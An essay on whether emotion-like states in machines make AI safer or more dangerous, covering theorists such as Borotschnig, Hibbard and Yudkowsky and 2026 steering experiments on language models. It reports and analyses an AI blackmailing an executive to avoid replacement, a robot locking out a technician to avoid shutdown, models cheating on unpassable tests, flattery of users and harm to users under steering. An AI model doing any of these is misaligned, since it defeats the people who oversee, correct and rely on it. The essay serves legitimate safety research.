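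Borotschnig's design has two sources of emotion, current needs and memory. In a cleaning robot with a low battery, the gap between its charge and the charge it needs produces a drive to find power. Its memory stores each earlier episode as a type of situation with an emotional tag. If the robot has often got stuck in rooms like the one it is in, its memory supplies a bad "hunch" and a bias towards leaving, but no details of what happened. The robot combines the two signals into one emotional state and uses it to choose a broad policy, such as "approach" or "flee", and then a specific movement. Afterwards it checks whether the movement helped and stores the new episode. Borotschnig treats these steps as a minimum. A variable that a programmer has merely named "fear" does not qualify, and by this standard neither does NEUCOGAR's 2016 simulation, which had no needs to meet and no actions to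 choose.

To keep the risk of consciousness low, he adds four constraints:

- The machine has no shared workspace in which any part can post any content for other parts to reuse.
- It does not represent its own internal states as such.
- It does not combine its episodes into a life story.
- Learning stays within each module, so that training does not tie the whole system together.

The first two constraints draw on theories that explain consciousness as the sharing of information across the brain, or as the brain's representation of its own states. A robot may still display "fear = 0.8" to its owner, as long as it never reads the number back and uses it to decide what to do. NEUCOGAR's dopamine level would probably be allowed too, since a single number that reaches the whole system can't carry arbitrary content. But an AI agent that writes notes to itself, including notes about its own state,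 and reads them before acting would not be allowed. Borotschnig lists general-purpose scratchpad text among the shared content he wants to exclude.

He offers a concrete architecture as proof that emotion-like control can satisfy all four constraints. He also identifies changes that keep a system within the constraints and gradual changes that lead it to violate them. He does not claim that a machine that meets the constraints feels nothing, or that one that violates them is conscious. His constraints are only as good as the theories behind them, and those theories have rivals. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, for example, argued that basic feelings arise in old structures deep beneath the cortex, which drive an animal to seek food or escape danger. If Panksepp was right, we should look for feeling in the cleaning robot's drive to recharge, which none of the four constraints would remove.

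## Would emotions make a superintelligence safer or more dangerous?

A state that works like fear can change what a machine does whether or not the machine feels afraid, so emotions could matter for safety even if machines never become conscious. In public, Vallverdú has mostly blamed people for the danger. In UABDivulga's *New Friends 4.0, emotional affordances for human-robot interaction* (May 2017), he argued that engineers had to implement emotions in robots correctly if robots were to support our species and not threaten it. He was mainly discussing the signals that pass between a robot and its user, and he did not explain what "correctly" would mean for a machine more intelligent than its designers.

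Vallverdú sounded more worried by April 2021. In *Jordi Vallverdú* (2021), an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, he predicted that robots that learn from us without control could do "great wonders and great barbarities", and told the audience that "the problem with robots is us, humans". One of his examples was the ultimatum game, in which two people can keep 100 euros only if they agree on how to split it. Western players usually refuse a very unequal split, but some people in Asia, Africa and South America accept a single euro, so what a machine learns about fairness depends on whom it learns from. He thought no machine felt anything yet, but he expected machines with enough sensors to do so eventually.

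This warning is about bad examples, so better examples might fix the problem. The usual worry about superintelligence is harder to resolve because it doesn't depend on the machine picking up anyone's vices.

### The emotional spam filter

Armstrong illustrates that worry in his introduction to the 2017 volume with a superintelligent spam filter. Its goal of stopping spam is harmless, but a powerful enough filter could achieve it by disabling the internet or killing everyone who might send spam. It could do this without hating anyone, because its goal leaves out nearly everything else people care about.

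The example depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Defenders of the thesis argue that even a very intelligent filter could put a clean inbox above human lives, because it could know exactly what people value without valuing it, much as a historian can understand a crusader's motives without wanting to go on a crusade. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it can't be used to predict which ones people will build.

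Suppose Gros is right that a superintelligence needs emotions to decide what to do next. Engineers could give the spam filter satisfaction when the inbox is clean, anxiety when traffic rises and curiosity about new kinds of spam. It would still try to get rid of spam, because these emotions only encode the same goal in another form. To refute the thesis, someone would have to show that high intelligence requires particular emotions, such as concern for others. Some people are brilliant but callous, which is evidence against that.

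The emotional processes Gros describes might still limit the damage, because they have preferred levels. A filter built this way could be content once fewer than one message in a thousand is spam, and would then have no reason to hunt down the last spammer, whereas a filter that minimises spam always has a reason to continue. But the protection fails if the filter also aims to be sure that the inbox will stay clean. If it is 99% sure, taking over the world's mail servers might make it 99.9% sure. Its designers would also have to make it content with some uncertainty.

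### A machine that loves everyone

An emotional architecture leaves the choice of goals open, so perhaps designers should choose a good emotion and build it in. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed love. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because a superintelligence could search them for loopholes. He reasoned that any learning machine needs values that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and that in people these values are emotions. Under his proposal, engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire that ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

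Hibbard foresaw several ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might kill unhappy people, so he modelled the machine on a mother who values each of her children. A machine that wanted to be with us might force its company on us, so he suggested rewarding it when we want to be with it. He also insisted that it should have no values in its own interest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, objected that the machine would value whatever its detector classified as happiness and might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that this objection is contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

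Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that the machine could easily tell human smiles from molecular smileys, but the difficulty is which of them it would count as smiles. If the training examples include human smiles, frowns, cats and boats, the rule "human smiles" fits them perfectly, but so does "anything shaped like a smile", because the examples contain no molecular smileys to separate the two rules. He compares this with a story, possibly untrue, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky also thinks Hibbard's plan would fail even with a perfect definition of a human smile, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

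Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that his idea was flawed, but he named a different flaw, which was that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He declared the smiley argument moot, but modifying people in this way is very close to wiring their faces into smiles. Yudkowsky was right about the main point, because "love" describes what the designer hopes for, while the machine gets a measurement and a reward.

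Researchers have continued to discuss the idea of a caring superintelligence since this exchange. *… But People Will Never Forget How You Made Them Feel* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has suggested giving an AI the disposition of a caring parent, and that Geoffrey Hinton has made related comments. The paper points out that parental care can go wrong. Overprotective parents keep their children from becoming independent, and in Munchausen syndrome by proxy a carer makes someone ill in order to look after them. A superintelligence rewarded for caring could likewise make people dependent on it without their noticing.

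Hibbard expected a superintelligence to hold intimate conversations with billions of people at once, which would give it enormous power to manipulate their emotions. It would not need emotions of its own to do so, since it could learn from examples which words frighten or comfort people. Real attachment to people, if engineers knew how to build it, would at least give the machine a reason not to exploit that knowledge.

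### Fear of accidents and fear of the off switch

Fear is another candidate for a protective emotion, because frightened animals avoid risks. Consider a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. It scores each action by adding the time it takes, in minutes, to 50 times the chance that the action will leave the robot out of service, and it chooses the action with the lowest score. The second part of the score is its fear signal. With invented numbers, the robot faces these choices:

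| Situation | Action | Minutes | Chance of going out of service | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp | Hurry | 1 | 10% | 6 |
| Wet ramp | Go slowly | 3 | 1% | 3.5 |
| Technician coming to switch it off | Wait | 0 | 90% | 45 |
| Technician coming to switch it off | Lock the door | 2 | 20% | 12 |

The fear signal makes the robot go slowly on the ramp, as the hospital wants, but it also makes the robot lock the technician out. Without the signal, the robot would hurry down the ramp and wait quietly for the technician.

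Turning the fear down does not help, because the robot is careful on the ramp only if the multiplier is above about 22, but it locks the door at anything above about 3. With other numbers, there could be a range where the robot is careful on the ramp and doesn't lock the door. But accidents are usually unlikely, whereas a shutdown is nearly certain once someone has decided on it, so a robot with a general fear of going out of service will often fear shutdown most.

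The designers could exclude authorised shutdowns from the signal. The robot would then also have to learn from examples how to tell a technician from a thief. It might start calling the technician whenever it reached a wet ramp, because an authorised shutdown would carry no penalty, while a fall would carry a large one.

A machine can resist shutdown without fear. Armstrong's filter cannot stop spam once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Fear gives a machine another reason to resist, which could apply even after its task is finished.

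Rivalry may be easier to avoid, because engineers have little reason to build envy or pride into a machine. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan argues that humans are built to think of subject and object as separate, and that an AI without our biological heritage could overcome this division. Such an AI might have no strong sense of self to defend against us.

But today's most capable systems do inherit something from human biology, because they learn from what people write. Vallverdú makes this point himself in *Discussion with Jordi Vallverdú #1*, a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin. He calls language models second-hand approaches to human cognition, since the people who wrote their training text had bodies that shaped how they reasoned. He also says that machines may come to understand reality in ways we cannot follow, and that this is "not tragic".

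### Altering emotions in language models

Researchers can now test whether emotion-like states change a machine's behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. They then recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent text as it passes through the model's layers. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a particular emotion, such as desperation.

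The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In messages where a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, though only the number changed. This doesn't show that the vectors affect what the model does, so the team tested that by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model works.

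In one test the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. At a steering strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations, its rate of blackmail changed as follows:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
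| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

The team also gave the model programming tasks that came with tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. Some of the cheating transcripts showed no sign of desperation, so a reader would not have known that anything was wrong.

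With other vectors, pleasant emotions were not always safer than unpleasant ones. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model became confident and expressed few moral reservations. This supports the view that some anxiety is protective. Steering towards "loving" made the model more likely to flatter people. When a user claimed to paint pictures that predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, while the "loving" version advised, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." That answer would have pleased the user, so Hibbard's machine might well have received a reward for it.

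In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a pain vector, distinct from fear, that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Their larger models almost never chose options that harmed the user, but steering with the pain vector made them do so far more often. A fear vector of the same size had much less effect. The models chose harm even when it offered no relief, so the researchers think the pain vector mostly disrupts the avoidance of harm.

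Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, that a machine with acceptable goals can still behave badly in a bad state. If a model's blackmail depended only on a goal of survival and a judgment that blackmail would work, steering the model toward desperation should make no difference, but it makes a large one. A defender of the standard account could reply that steering changes the goal by making survival matter more. That would fit one transcript in which the desperate model calls blackmail its "only chance to survive". On either reading, a designer who checks a machine's goals only when it is calm could miss the danger.

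The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the released version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Steering may also push a model further than ordinary use would. Jhaveri and colleagues report that when the conversation alone activated the pain direction, without steering, the model never chose the harmful option.

There is less evidence from unsteered models. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders put several models under pressure over eight turns of conversation. More than 70% of the runs with Google's Gemma 27B contained strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Jhaveri and colleagues then repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers without steering it. It expressed more frustration, and its rate of looking at the answer key rose by 38 percentage points.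 Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking. Jhaveri and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Emotion vectors do not seem to require much intelligence. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models, the smallest being the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. A separate classifier detected the expected change in emotion in 37 of 40 comparisons. These tests measured the tone of the text, not whether the models behaved well. But finding the vectors in a model as weak as GPT-2 suggests they come from learning to predict human writing.

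That origin is one reason why the vectors do not show that the model feels anything. To predict what a desperate character will do, a model needs some representation of desperation, and it can use the same representation when it plays an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the team found no lasting mood. The same method could produce a vector for hunger, which would not show that the model is hungry.

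The names of the vectors are also approximate. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts and noted that the same concept gives a different vector when paired with a different opposite. A "desperate" vector may therefore not match what a psychologist means by desperation.

The vectors could still be useful as warning signs. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) proposes watching for spikes in desperation or panic and checking the model's output more closely when they occur. It advises against training models to hide emotion, because they might learn to conceal the state and keep acting on it. Most evaluations start with a fresh copy of a model that has not yet failed at anything. Jhaveri and colleagues want evaluators to give it a history of successes and failures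 first.
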